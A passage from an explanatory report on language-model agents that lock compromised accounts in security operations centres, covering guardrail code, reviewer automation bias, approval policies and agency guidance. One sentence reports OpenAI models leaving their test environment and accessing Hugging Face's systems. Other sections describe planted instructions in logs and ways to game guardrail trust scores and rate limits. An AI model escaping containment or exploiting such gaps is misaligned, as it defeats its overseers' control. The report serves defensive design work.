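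|---|---|---|
| Clean the log | Removes or neutralizes text that resembles an instruction, and labels each field with its source | Labels the user agent text as untrusted |
| Check the request | Rejects any proposal without the required fields, including the action, target, evidence and undo command | Accepts a request to revoke the user's access that cites the sign-in record |
| Consult the registers | Looks up how critical the target is, the user's role, and any approved maintenance or changes | Finds a standard user |
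| Check the evidence | Compares the trust score of the evidence's source with a threshold | Accepts the identity provider's record |
| Check the limits | Counts recent disruptive actions, and checks that monitoring and sign-in systems would stay reachable | Finds one lockout, within the limit |
| Give a verdict | Allows, blocks or escalates the action | Allows it |

The asset register sorts machines into tiers, with Tier 0 for the most critical, such as domain controllers. Agent-Lock blocks any disruptive action against a Tier 0 asset, whatever the evidence. For lower tiers, the trust score matters. It changes after each case according to

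new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad, and η sets how fast the score changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, η is 0.1 and a log source has a score of 0.9. One bad outcome lowers the score to 0.81 and a second to 0.73, so the source can no longer justify a disruptive action. It needs three good outcomes to pass the threshold again. An attacker who could supply accurate evidence for a while might use this rule to build up trust before planting something false.

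The rate limit in Addington's design escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. If lockouts count as medium-risk, this would catch a sudden burst but not an agent that locked one account every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. The design also includes longer-term budgets for each asset and user, but the paper gives no values for them.

The paper's sample code is less strict than its design. The Tier 0 rule covers only shutting down and isolating machines, and the evidence rule covers only blocking network addresses, so neither would check a request to revoke a user's access. The evidence rule also looks only at the first source the agent lists, so an agent could list a trusted source first and rely on an untrusted one listed second. A company would need to extend the code before using it for accounts.

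### What the Agent-Lock test measured

Addington tested Agent-Lock on the 50 simulated incidents mentioned earlier, running each five times. Twenty were real threats, 15 were unusual but low-risk events, and the other 15 were those with planted instructions or false logs. The test compared GPT-4 without safeguards, GPT-4 with only a check of the request's format, and GPT-4 with Agent-Lock.

| Result | No safeguards | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
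|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats handled correctly | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong actions on low-risk events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong actions on planted instructions and false logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock blocked 6% of the correct responses to real threats. With the earlier loss figures for an ordinary account, the drop in correct responses from 98% to 94% adds 4 units of loss per real threat, while preventing wrong actions removes 1.4 units per low-risk event. On these figures, Agent-Lock is worthwhile if there are more than about three low-risk events for each real threat, a ratio most SOCs would easily exceed.

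The zeros come from 30 distinct incidents. A system that went wrong in 10% of such incidents would still handle 30 of them without an error about one time in 25. The test also covered only the checks on individual proposals. It did not measure whether the budgets, the safeguard most needed in the Entra incident, stop a batch of wrong lockouts.

Removing one check from Agent-Lock gave a worse result than having no safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, and the paper does not explain it. When Addington switched off only the evidence check, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded, compared with none when it was on. But GPT-4 with no safeguards went wrong in only 22% of the 15 incidents with planted instructions or false logs. Even if planted instructions had caused all those errors, only about a third of the ten would have succeeded.

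### The guarantee for critical assets

Addington also offers a proof that no disruptive action against a Tier 0 asset can get through, even if an attacker has altered one of the log records the agent reads. The rule's verdict depends only on the action and the asset's tier, so nothing in a log can change it. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the attacker altered every log record, provided that the register and the code stayed intact.

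The register is therefore the weak point. If someone has filed a domain controller under Tier 2, the rule doesn't protect it. Agent-Lock updates the register hourly from the company's inventory and caches each tier for up to an hour, so a correction could take nearly two hours to take effect. An attacker who can edit the inventory can change the tiers without access to Agent-Lock.

Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the register as Tier 0, which means the agent cannot isolate it. This protects a new server that nobody has recorded yet, but it would also protect a machine that an attacker had connected to the network.

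The proof also assumes that each action has only the effects Agent-Lock predicts. Cloudflare's engineers made a similar assumption when they deleted old credentials that their storage service was still using. The rule would allow an agent to disable a service account that a Tier 0 system depends on, because the account itself is not Tier 0. The reachability check might catch this if the company had recorded the dependency, but Addington has not tested that check.

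Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee prevents the agent from isolating or shutting down a domain controller that an attacker has taken over. The published procedure logs a blocked action and returns an error to the agent, but it pages a person only when an action is escalated. The company could therefore have strong evidence that an intruder controls its most important server without anyone being paged. Escalating blocked actions on Tier 0 assets would page someone without weakening the guarantee, since the agent still could not act alone.

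Microsoft Defender can automatically contain a compromised critical asset by blocking only specific kinds of traffic, to stop the attack from spreading while the asset keeps working normally.

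## What human reviewers catch and miss

Fixed code such as Agent-Lock can send a doubtful action to a person, and a company can also use an approval gate, which requires a person to approve every lockout. Either helps only if that person can tell false findings from true ones. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong lockout or to overlook an intruder because the system reported nothing.

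### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

The most direct evidence comes from a trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups and had each analyst classify 25 of these emails as malicious or harmless.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and explanation |
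|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown |
| Blind | 59 | Same as for the aware group | Hidden |

Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails used in the trial, so Bono planted some. For each one, Bono reversed the agent's verdict and attached an explanation that fit the wrong verdict and did not obviously conflict with the email. Every analyst received one false positive and one false negative, along with 4 malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly.

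| Type of email | Analysts' answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong (false positive) | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong (false negative) | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The agent's verdicts of "harmless" helped analysts clear emails that were in fact harmless, but also led them to miss far more of the attacks that the agent had missed. Both differences were statistically significant.

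The differences for malicious verdicts were not significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp them. The aware group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the 54% is 30 of 56 people. Those counts are consistent with anything from a 13-point drop in wrong approvals to a 24-point rise, so some rubber-stamping remains possible. Analysts also often misjudged these emails without any influence from the agent, as 48% of the control group did.

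### What an approval gate would let through

The earlier threshold calculations use the aware group's rates for the human reviewer. Suppose an upstream agent reports 100 attacks, of which 80 are real, and reviewers perform as the analysts did.

| | Real attacks | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Reviewers who see the verdict approve | 70 | 11 | 87% |
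| Reviewers who do not see it approve | 66 | 10 | 87% |

When reviewers can see the verdict, the gate stops about 9 wrongful lockouts but leaves about 10 real attacks uncontained. The threshold calculations showed that this is not worthwhile for ordinary accounts but can be for a critical service account. Because only 56 people judged a planted false positive, the true precision after review could plausibly be from 84% to 90%.

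The analysts were classifying emails rather than approving lockouts. They worked from saved files, whereas someone reviewing the Romanian sign-in could search the company's logs or phone the employee. Microsoft was also testing its own product. Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, but a real approval gate would include careless reviewers.

The payment scheme may also have encouraged analysts to approve false positives. Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless email, plus a bonus for speed. Ignoring the speed bonus, answering "malicious" earned more points on average whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. Someone deciding whether to disable a payroll account should require a much higher probability than that.

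Signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's skill from their strictness, gives a rough estimate of the effect of stricter instructions. Under its standard model, equally skilled reviewers who approved only 20% of false findings would approve about 59% of real ones. Precision would rise to 92%, but 33 of the 80 real attacks would go uncontained. This would raise the expected value of checking first from 1.3 to about 17 units for the critical service account in the earlier example, but it would make the gate even less worthwhile for an ordinary account.

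### Attacks hidden among closed cases

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this because analysts tend to agree with the agent's harmless verdicts, so reviewing those emails takes time and adds little protection. When analysts skipped them and the agent made no errors, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If the agent had a precision and recall of 80% and a fifth of emails were malicious, they would find 3.1 times as many. Based on a comparison with the blind group, about 83% of the gain in both cases came from the shorter queue, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

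The trial's rates suggest that reviewing closed emails would still catch a substantial number of attacks. Suppose employees report 500 emails, 100 of them malicious. The agent flags 80 of the malicious emails and closes 400 emails, including the other 20 malicious ones.

| Who reviews the 400 closed emails | Malicious emails caught overall | Harmless closed emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|
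| Nobody | 70 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 81 | 53 |
| Analysts who do not see it | 87 | 133 |

Reviewing the closed emails would take about 12 hours at 1.8 minutes each. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they match its totals for a full queue only if they are minutes.) Analysts who saw the verdict would therefore spend more than an hour for each extra malicious email they caught, and a company might reasonably decide not to review the closed emails.

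A more serious problem is that nobody would see the agent's misses. If its recall fell from 80% to 50%, analysts would receive fewer malicious emails and might assume that fewer had been sent. Many teams are poorly equipped to notice the drop. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), from the security training organization SANS Institute, reports that only 25% of surveyed practitioners said they track recall.

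Random audits take less work than reviewing everything. If 5% of closed emails are malicious, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors will miss some malicious emails, so they need a larger sample to have the same chance of recognizing one. At the trial's error rates, they would need 110 emails if they saw the agent's verdict and 71 if they did not, so audits should hide the verdict. A second analyst should check anything the auditor calls malicious, because the control group misjudged 35% of ordinary harmless emails.

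Audits are much harder when missed attacks are rare. In the invented example of 10,000 alerts, only 10 of the 9,415 closed alerts were attacks. A random sample would need about 2,400 closed alerts to have a 95% chance of including even one of those attacks. A SOC could instead sample most heavily where it expects mistakes, such as alerts closed after empty searches, and take a smaller random sample of the rest to look for unexpected ones. An audit can reveal that the agent is missing attacks, but any attacks outside the sample will remain uncontained.

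### Analysts with an AI assistant

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, gives a more favorable picture of people working with AI. CSA randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts with either an AI investigation tool from Dropzone AI or conventional security tools. One alert was about access to cloud storage, and the other was about failed sign-ins to Entra ID, which suggested that someone was trying stolen passwords.

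| Alert | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 45% |
| Failed sign-ins | 85% | 63% | 61% |

These accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without AI, which would make the gains much smaller. Dropzone, a corporate member of the Alliance, supported the project, though *SOC Analyst Fatigue* says the company had no influence on the content.

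The CSA study shows that an AI assistant can help analysts reach the right conclusion, but not how often they would catch the assistant's errors, because CSA does not describe planting any in the AI's findings. Virtualization Review reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 even though their accuracy differed, so a reviewer's confidence in a lockout is weak evidence that the lockout is right.

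*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on six experienced analysts who used an AI companion in a large university's working security operations center. The companion investigated alerts and drafted reports, but could not change the systems it searched. The analysts used it on 108 tickets over about three months. They reused at least some of its text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%.

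The analysts often knew things that the companion could not look up. The companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which flags a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections on their own devices. Similarly, someone who knows how often the marketing team travels could help judge the Romanian sign-in.

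The analysts also removed the recommended action from 10 of the 30 reports with a malicious verdict. In two of these cases, someone had already disabled the user or blocked the traffic, and in the other eight the analysts lowered the verdict. The analysts were therefore not approving every report unchanged, but this does not establish that they were right. Nobody independently checked the tickets, and the analysts chose which ones to give the companion.

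One analyst caught an invented web domain in a draft by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed alert. But the records include only the fabrications that someone noticed, so they can't show what share analysts caught.

The SANS survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT professionals has the same limitation (SANS, 2026). About two-thirds of practitioners said that AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Another 32% said it had never happened, but some of them may have followed bad guidance without realizing it. Bromiley, who also works for a security vendor, reports that 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025.

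Practitioners were most reluctant to trust AI to confirm that a threat is real, the kind of judgment that leads to a lockout. Only 30% were confident it could do so without human review, compared with 49% for classifying threats. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advised "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

### Experts and automation bias

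Findings from other fields are mixed on how far expertise protects people from wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned previously correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

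That 7% is not comparable with the 46% of false negatives that Bono's aware group missed, because the 46% includes emails the analysts would have misjudged anyway. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education responded to advice. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers, and the public changed 11.6%. Cadets also took account of how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public switched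 at almost the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain this, but their skill at the task could also explain much of it. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025.

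Some studies found little or no automation bias, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025). The review covered 37 studies and found that results differed even among tests of experts using similar systems. One possible reason is that experts can often decide from the raw data without relying on the AI's explanation.

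This favors SOC reviewers who know the company and its users. Bono's analysts were outsiders reading unfamiliar organizations' emails, while the analysts Banstola and colleagues observed had worked in the same SOC for at least six months. But nobody has compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same planted errors, so the size of any advantage from familiarity is unknown.

### Evidence for different review designs

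Chowdhury and Tanvir note that few studies measure how the display of a finding affects analysts' decisions. The evidence for particular display designs therefore comes partly from other fields.

The university SOC's experience gives some support for showing reviewers raw evidence. At first, the companion reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages it had found. Use gradually rose, to 47.9% of tickets in the last four weeks. The language model wrote the text but could not produce the images, so analysts could use them to confirm a search result without repeating the search. Other changes, including a new report layout, may also have contributed to the increase.

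A genuine screenshot can still support a false finding. In the companion's clearest error, an alert linked to a page about some malware as background information. The companion looked up the malware and reported it as present on the affected computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been real but would not have shown that the malware was on the computer. Reviewers considering a lockout need the record that ties the evidence to the account.

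Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI when checking the AI was much easier than doing the task alone. In other research, explanations increased overreliance. Raw evidence doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Bono's analysts had the original emails and still approved about half of the planted false positives.

Reviewers could also judge a case before they see the agent's verdict. Liu and Gao cite evidence that this reduces overreliance in people, although a similar precaution did not protect language models' correct answers. Bono's control group, which never saw the verdict, caught more of the attacks the agent missed than the aware group did, but misjudged more harmless emails. Showing reviewers the verdict after they record their own might combine the strengths of both groups, but Bono did not test that.

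A reviewer asked to approve a lockout knows that the agent suspects the account. To hide that suspicion, a SOC would have to mix lockout requests with closed alerts and ask the reviewer to judge each one. Those judgments could also be used to audit whether the closed alerts should have been closed.

Rejecting an action should take no more effort than approving it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation, reviewers may approve lockouts they doubt.

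Indirect evidence supports limiting reviewers' workload. In the CSA study, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the storage alert to the later failed sign-in alert without AI, and by 16% with it. CSA attributes this to fatigue, but the second alert may have been harder to investigate. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people may either accept an AI's advice too readily or stop using it. None of these studies tested a limit on the number of reviews per shift.

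Even a modest share of alerts could fill a reviewer's day. Large companies receive 3,000 or more alerts a day, according to Fuchs (2026) in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*. An agent that reported attacks at the rate in the invented example would send about 175 findings a day to the approval gate. Reviewing them would take more than eight hours without a break if each took 2.8 minutes, the time Bono's aware group spent on each malicious email.

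Planted test cases can measure whether reviewers still catch mistakes, as they did in Bono's trial. The trial did not test whether planted cases also make reviewers more careful. A SOC could insert false findings about test accounts and count how many of them its reviewers approve. It would need about 96 such findings to estimate a wrong-approval rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. If one in every 25 requests were a test, that would take 2,400 reviews, so a small team would have to pool its results instead of scoring each reviewer separately.

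## Which responses should wait for a person

Waiting for a reviewer like those in Bono's trial usually does more harm than it prevents for an ordinary account, but it can be worthwhile for a critical service account. A company therefore has to decide in advance which responses wait for a person and what happens if that person is unavailable.

### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose the upstream agent reports at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that someone has taken over the marketing account. The company could have set up the response in any of four ways.

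| Arrangement | First five minutes | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The account stays open while the request waits | The account stays open |
| Temporary action, then review | The agent locks the account and requests a review | The lock expires or stays, depending on the setting |
| Action with a right to veto | The agent announces the lockout and waits, here for five minutes | The agent locks the account after five minutes |
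| Full automation | The agent locks the account | The account stays locked until the user recovers it or complains |

The earlier loss figures show how much is lost in each case when the person doesn't reply. The next table gives expected values for a finding that is 80% likely to be true. If damage builds up evenly over 29 minutes, waiting five minutes for a veto loses about 17 of the 100 units at stake.

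| Arrangement, if nobody answers | Ordinary user | Critical service account |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary action | −2 to 78 | −100 to −20 |
| Veto within five minutes | 64 | −34 |
| Full automation | 78 | −20 |

The range for temporary action depends on the expiry setting. At the low end, the intruder returns when the lock expires and does all the damage the lock had prevented.

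If nobody answers, the agent should therefore lock the ordinary account but leave the service account running. In both cases, a veto that nobody uses is worse than acting immediately, because the agent waits and then acts anyway. Five minutes is short even with someone on duty, since a reviewer who needed 2.8 minutes per case, as Bono's analysts did, would have to open the request within about two minutes.

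*Phishing and Persistence*, by the security company Darktrace, describes a case in which a manual approval requirement let an attack through. Darktrace's software recommended holding a suspicious email sent from the same location as an earlier unusual sign-in, but the customer's setup required a person to approve the hold, and the email reached its recipient. Darktrace sells the automatic response that this customer had not enabled, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the case.

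### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, recommends that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval and never leave that decision to the agent. An agent that rated its own actions could skip human approval by mistake or because of planted text. The telecom system described earlier comes close to letting the agent decide, because its response agent supplies figures that help determine whether an analyst sees the case.

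The agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action in advance. They list system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the network) and deletion of critical records as actions where a mistake could do serious harm. They accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is weaker protection than it appears because language models make many of the same mistakes.

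Agents should also stop and escalate when they are uncertain. Stopping is a safe default for an agent about to delete records, but an agent that stops before locking out an intruder leaves the intruder in the system.

Account lockouts are not among the examples, so each company must classify them itself. The agencies suggest rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Suspending one marketing employee is a much smaller step by that standard than suspending 500 people. But the agencies also advise organizations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that advice would rule out most lockouts by a language-model agent. The agencies do not address whether a rule that a person approved in advance, like the one Expel's customer wrote, counts as prior approval.

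The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed the subject again on July 24, after OpenAI models left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The directorate expects that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It still recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and wants people to be able to review AI-driven actions and reverse them where necessary. Neither document sets a time limit for approval or covers what should happen if the approver does not reply.

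### NIST on agents and stolen credentials

The US standards agency NIST has not settled which agent actions need approval. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, lists automated lockdown as one way AI can help defenders. The draft also calls for human review of AI-enabled responses but does not specify whether the review comes before or after the action. In spring 2026, NIST was still analyzing more than 1,400 comments on the draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026).

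A second NIST project concerns the identities of agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose agents that take or recommend security actions as a possible use case. They ask how to link an agent's action to the person who authorized it, but set no requirements. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST is also developing security controls for single agents and groups of agents, described in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The controls project got that name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

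NIST's rules on stolen credentials are firmer. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to people who sign in to government systems. An organization that detects a compromised authenticator, such as a password or security key, must promptly suspend, invalidate or destroy it, and should set time limits for doing so.

If the organization only suspects a compromise, it may suspend the authenticator temporarily. It should lift the suspension once the user signs in with another valid authenticator and asks to reactivate the suspended one, so the user does the review. The employee in Romania could use a security key to restore a suspended password at 2 a.m. An intruder who had only the password could not, but one who had also registered a second factor could, so a company should accept only authenticators that the user registered before the suspicious sign-in.

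NIST explains that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually has worse consequences than invalidating one in error. In the terms used earlier, B is larger than C, so the threshold for acting is below 50%. The rule does not require a person to approve the invalidation. It is easier to justify than a rule for whole accounts, because a user with a second authenticator can still sign in.

### Approval policies in practice

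Some companies require approval for every response. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) reports on a talk by Ankit Gupta of the auto lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, who built AI assistants for their companies' security operations centers. Under their "no gate, no action" policy, the assistants can only read data unless an analyst approves a response. A second rule, "no citations, no trust", requires them to support every claim with specific evidence.

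Gupta and Mittal reported that average detection time fell by 36%, average response time by 22%, and false positives by 16 percentage points. They attributed these gains to summaries and evidence gathering, and said that letting the model decide or act would create new incidents. Their figures don't include a comparison between the gate and automatic lockouts that analysts review afterward. Even a faster investigation may be too slow. If a response used to take an hour, a 22% cut would leave about 47 minutes, well over the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

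The security company Blackpoint Cyber sells the opposite arrangement. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, its agent suspends a Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning, all without human approval. It sends cases below its confidence threshold to an analyst. Containment takes under two minutes on average and as little as 21 seconds.

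Blackpoint bases its case on speed. Pondurance, another security company, does the same in a Business Wire announcement of a service that responds to high-confidence threats "without human delay". BDO's *Advancing AI Powered SecOps* also raises concerns about shrinking decision times, but it keeps analysts in control of response decisions and uses agents to speed up the investigation instead.

Speed justifies automatic suspension only if the findings are accurate enough, and Blackpoint does not publish the share of its suspensions that were wrong. Its two announcements of July 8, 2026 also give different figures for the agent's training. One mentions millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches, while the press release (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026) mentions nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

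Security teams may also lack the staff to approve every response. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert. Analysts who cannot keep up with alerts are unlikely to answer approval requests within minutes. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies that will run thousands of agents. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues, by contrast, that agents need human authorization that a company can verify.

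"No gate, no action" is hardest to defend for extra sign-in checks and session revocation. A legitimate user can recover from either within a minute, so the gate prevents little harm, but the delay gives an intruder as much time as delaying any other response would.

### An illustrative allocation for five cases

A company can also set different rules for each kind of account. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a published set of example rules, lets an agent disable an ordinary account after several high-confidence alerts and unusual activity. It requires human approval to disable an administrator's account and management approval for a listed executive's. It exempts critical service accounts unless they meet special criteria. The rules set no time limit for these approvals.

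The next table adds time limits. Its numbers are based on the invented loss figures used throughout, so a company would need to replace them with its own.

| Who or what the agent flags | First response, without waiting | Evidence required | Who decides next | Time limit and result of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Suspend the account and end its sessions | 25% probability and a trusted record about this account | Analyst on duty | One hour; the suspension stays, but the user can lift it with an older second factor |
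| Executive | End sessions, require a second factor and block sensitive downloads | Same as for an ordinary user | Security lead, who can veto a suspension | 10 minutes; the agent suspends the account |
| Administrator | Remove administrative rights and end sessions | Same, plus a second source or a change that no approved request explains | Security lead, or a deputy if the lead is the person flagged | 15 minutes; the rights stay removed and the request goes to the next person |
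| Critical service account | Restrict it to its usual server | 25% probability, a trusted record and no matching approved change | Service owner and security lead together | 30 minutes; the restriction stays, and the agent does not disable the account |
| 500 users at once | Pause lockouts from that detector and require an extra sign-in check | The number of users alone | Incident lead | 15 minutes; the pause and the checks stay |

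For the ordinary user, a cutoff of 25% leaves room for error in the cost estimates, since the earlier thresholds were at most 23%.

Locking an executive's account is more disruptive, but an intruder can also do more damage with it, so seniority alone is a poor reason to leave the account open. Executives usually have an assistant or a phone number on file, which makes a quick check realistic. The block on downloads limits the damage during those ten minutes.

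An intruder with administrative rights can create new accounts, switch off monitoring and reverse the lockout. Under the table, the agent therefore removes those rights before anyone approves, whereas under the example rules it would wait. The flagged person must not be able to approve the request, or the intruder could approve it. Besides the emergency accounts described earlier, the agent needs a rule against removing the last working administrator.

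Restricting the service account is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 25%, but disabling it is better than restricting it only above 92%. People should decide whether to disable it, using evidence from another source. Restriction does little if the intruder is already working on the account's usual server, so the approval request should include where the suspicious activity came from.

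Nobody can review 500 lockouts one at a time in an emergency. At 2.8 minutes each, the reviews would take more than 23 hours, and a help desk that restores ten accounts an hour would need 50 hours to undo the lockouts. The incident lead should instead judge the detector by a random sample of 20 accounts, which four analysts could check in 14 minutes. If none of the 20 is compromised, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the 500 are, assuming that the analysts judge correctly. This limit is well below the 33% threshold calculated earlier for a batch of 100 wrong lockouts, so the pause should continue. Accounts that a different detector also flags can still go through the ordinary procedure.

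### Expanding and withdrawing an agent's authority

The Five Eyes agencies recommend graduated autonomy, in which continuous evaluation determines when an agent gains or loses authority. They give no numbers, but the thresholds in the table suggest some. A company needs only three correct findings in a row to be 95% confident that more than 25% of an agent's findings are right, but it needs 38 in a row to be equally confident that more than 92% are. Intrusions into critical service accounts are rare enough that 38 cases could take years to collect, so people will have to keep deciding how to respond to them.

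An agent can build a track record before it has any authority. Blackpoint ran its agent alongside analysts until the recommendations consistently matched their validated judgments. But an agent can learn the analysts' mistakes, so a better test compares each finding with what the company learned later, such as a confirmed business trip. A suspension that draws no complaint should not count as correct by default, since the user may have been on vacation.

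A company should reduce an agent's authority faster than it expands it. Suppose 95% of an agent's lockouts have been right. If four of the next 20 are wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce four or more errors less than 2% of the time. The company could then require approval for that kind of lockout until it finds the cause. If the errors turn out to be a coincidence, the company will have responded more slowly for a while. In its draft, NIST similarly asks organizations to define triggers for rolling back an AI component and to evaluate false positives after an incident.

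The count should start again after any important change to the agent. Blackpoint's agent retrains on analysts' decisions with every incident, so last quarter's error rate may not describe the version now in use. The company should also keep separate counts for each detector and each response.

### What the decision record must contain

These measurements require a record of every decision, including the requests that people rejected. NIST's draft calls for organizations to preserve the logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains of AI systems used in a response. The Five Eyes agencies add the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved, but warn that complete logs can be so large and repetitive that people struggle to find what matters. A short record with pointers to the full logs avoids that problem. An invented record for the marketing account could look like this:

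| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Someone other than the employee may have signed in; stated confidence 0.95, corrected to 50% |
| Evidence | Pointers to the sign-in and download records, each labeled with its source |
| Missing evidence | The travel list did not respond |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the detection rule and the response policy |
| Authority | The rule that allows suspension at 25%, and the name of the manager who approved it |
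| Action | Account suspended and sessions ended at 02:04; change confirmed |
| Review | An analyst opened the case at 02:31, saw the original records and kept the suspension |
| Outcome | The employee confirmed the trip at 08:10; the finding was false |

The review entry should include what the analyst saw, because someone who saw only "account compromised, 0.95" had no fair chance to notice the failed search. If nobody answered, the entry should include that too. Otherwise, a lockout that took effect by default could later look like one a person approved.

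An approval should cover one action on one account and then expire. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up and the agent keeps relying on them, which lets an attacker use sensitive account functions. A reusable approval for lockouts would create the same weakness. Booth and colleagues ask how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny having authorized an action. The Five Eyes agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

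### Who answers for a wrong lockout

The Five Eyes agencies tell organizations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors and to define legal accountability in their policies. To show why this is difficult, they describe a group of agents that approves payments. Each agent makes part of the decision, so after a mistake nobody can easily tell which part caused it.

Gupta and Mittal would "make humans own the decision". That is reasonable if the approver had the evidence, enough time and a real option to refuse, but it is unfair to an analyst who had seconds to approve a finding when other people chose the detector and wrote the policy. A company that blamed the analyst would also leave the faulty detector in place.

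It is fairer to assign responsibility according to what each person controlled. The manager who approved a rule is responsible for the automatic lockouts it permits, including those that take effect because nobody replied. An approver is responsible for a decision that the available evidence should have prevented. If an outdated travel list caused the error, the list's owner has to correct it, but the manager who let the agent depend on the list is still accountable to the locked-out employee.

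Outsourcing increases the number of companies involved in a wrongful suspension. Blackpoint sells its agent to managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. An employee of one company may therefore be wrongly suspended by a second company's software and depend on a third for support. The contracts between these companies should settle who restores the account, how quickly, and who pays for the lost work.

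The employee also needs to know whom to call. Under NIST's identity rules, an organization should notify users when it invalidates an authenticator and give clear instructions and contact details for anyone who disputes the event. If an account is suspended, that message has to go through a channel the suspension does not block, such as the employee's personal phone.
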